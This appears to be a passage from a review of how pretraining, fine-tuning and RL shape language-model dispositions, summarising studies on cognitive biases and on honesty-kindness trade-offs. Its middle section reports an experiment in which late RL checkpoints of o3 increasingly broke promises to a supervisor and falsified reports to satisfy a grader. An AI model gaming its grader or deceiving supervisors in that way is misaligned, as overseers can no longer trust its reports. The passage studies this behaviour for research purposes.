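Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, because chance differences between runs can also affect biases.

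Each finished model then had 32 bias scores, and the researchers tested whether models with similar scores tended to share a pretrained model or fine-tuning data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which is near 0 when a grouping is no better than chance and 1 when the groups are perfectly distinct. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. Biases were therefore more similar among models that shared pretraining than among those that shared fine-tuning data, though even the better grouping was loose. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

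This design can show that a trait depends more on one choice than on another, but only within the range of choices tested. Itzhak and colleagues compared two instruction datasets, neither of which was designed to remove or create biases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and measured errors of judgement, so it is only indirect evidence about RL and values.

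An invented example shows how much the choice of datasets matters. The numbers are scores for some trait after fine-tuning.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 64 | 100 |

The choice of model accounts for 99% of the variance in the scores with datasets 1 and 2, but 50% with datasets 1 and 3, even though the models are the same and differ by 40 points on every dataset. A variance share from a crossed design describes only the models and data in the sample, as Lewontin argued about genes and environments. The same limit applies to the earlier finding that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently ten reward models ranked words.

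### Following a trait through training

Another approach is to measure a disposition at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Højmark and colleagues did this to test whether RL made o3 more inclined to do what its grader rewards rather than what its developers intend. This inclination is hard to observe directly, because the two behaviours are identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

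They separated the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

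| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. With the honesty-rewarding grader, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one, and with the other grader it broke more. These changes can't both be described as RL diluting a single level of niceness. A developer who tested the model only when it expected honesty to be rewarded would have concluded that RL had made it more trustworthy.

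Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

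All the checkpoints came from the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining can't explain the trend. The researchers also checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. However, they followed only one RL run, which had no safety training. The result shows that this kind of RL increased grader-following in this model, but not what the same amount of RL with different rewards would have done.

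The starting model probably matters too. Højmark and colleagues ran one of the coding-style tests on two open models before and after other researchers trained them to exploit their graders. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Crossed designs and checkpoints can be combined, as Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did for the conflict between honesty and kindness. They used situations like one in which a friend asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker, who would give it one star out of five, must choose among replies such as "not amazing". Psychologists had already modelled how people choose. Each possible reply has a total value:

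U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made

The third term covers the speaker's wish to be seen as striking a particular balance between the first two. Researchers can use many replies to infer the weights that best explain them.

Murthy and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two sets of preference data and two methods, the RL algorithm PPO and direct preference optimisation. They estimated the value weights at regular intervals in all eight combinations. The weights changed more in the first quarter of training than in the remaining three quarters. The preference data had some effect, but Qwen continued to put more weight on being informative than Llama did. PPO, unlike direct preference optimisation, brought all four of its combinations to roughly the same balance between trying to appear informative and trying to appear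 kind. The later training thus overrode the starting model's influence on one aspect of politeness but not on others.

This method gives more detail than a single alignment score, but only for values that someone has already modelled in people. Both models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the differences between them may not all come from pretraining.

No single experiment in these studies varied the amount of pretraining, the amount of RL and the behaviour that RL rewarded. An experiment that did would test the ratio argument directly. If the ratio predicted values, models with the same ratio would end up with similar dispositions even when RL had rewarded honesty in some and successful deception in others.
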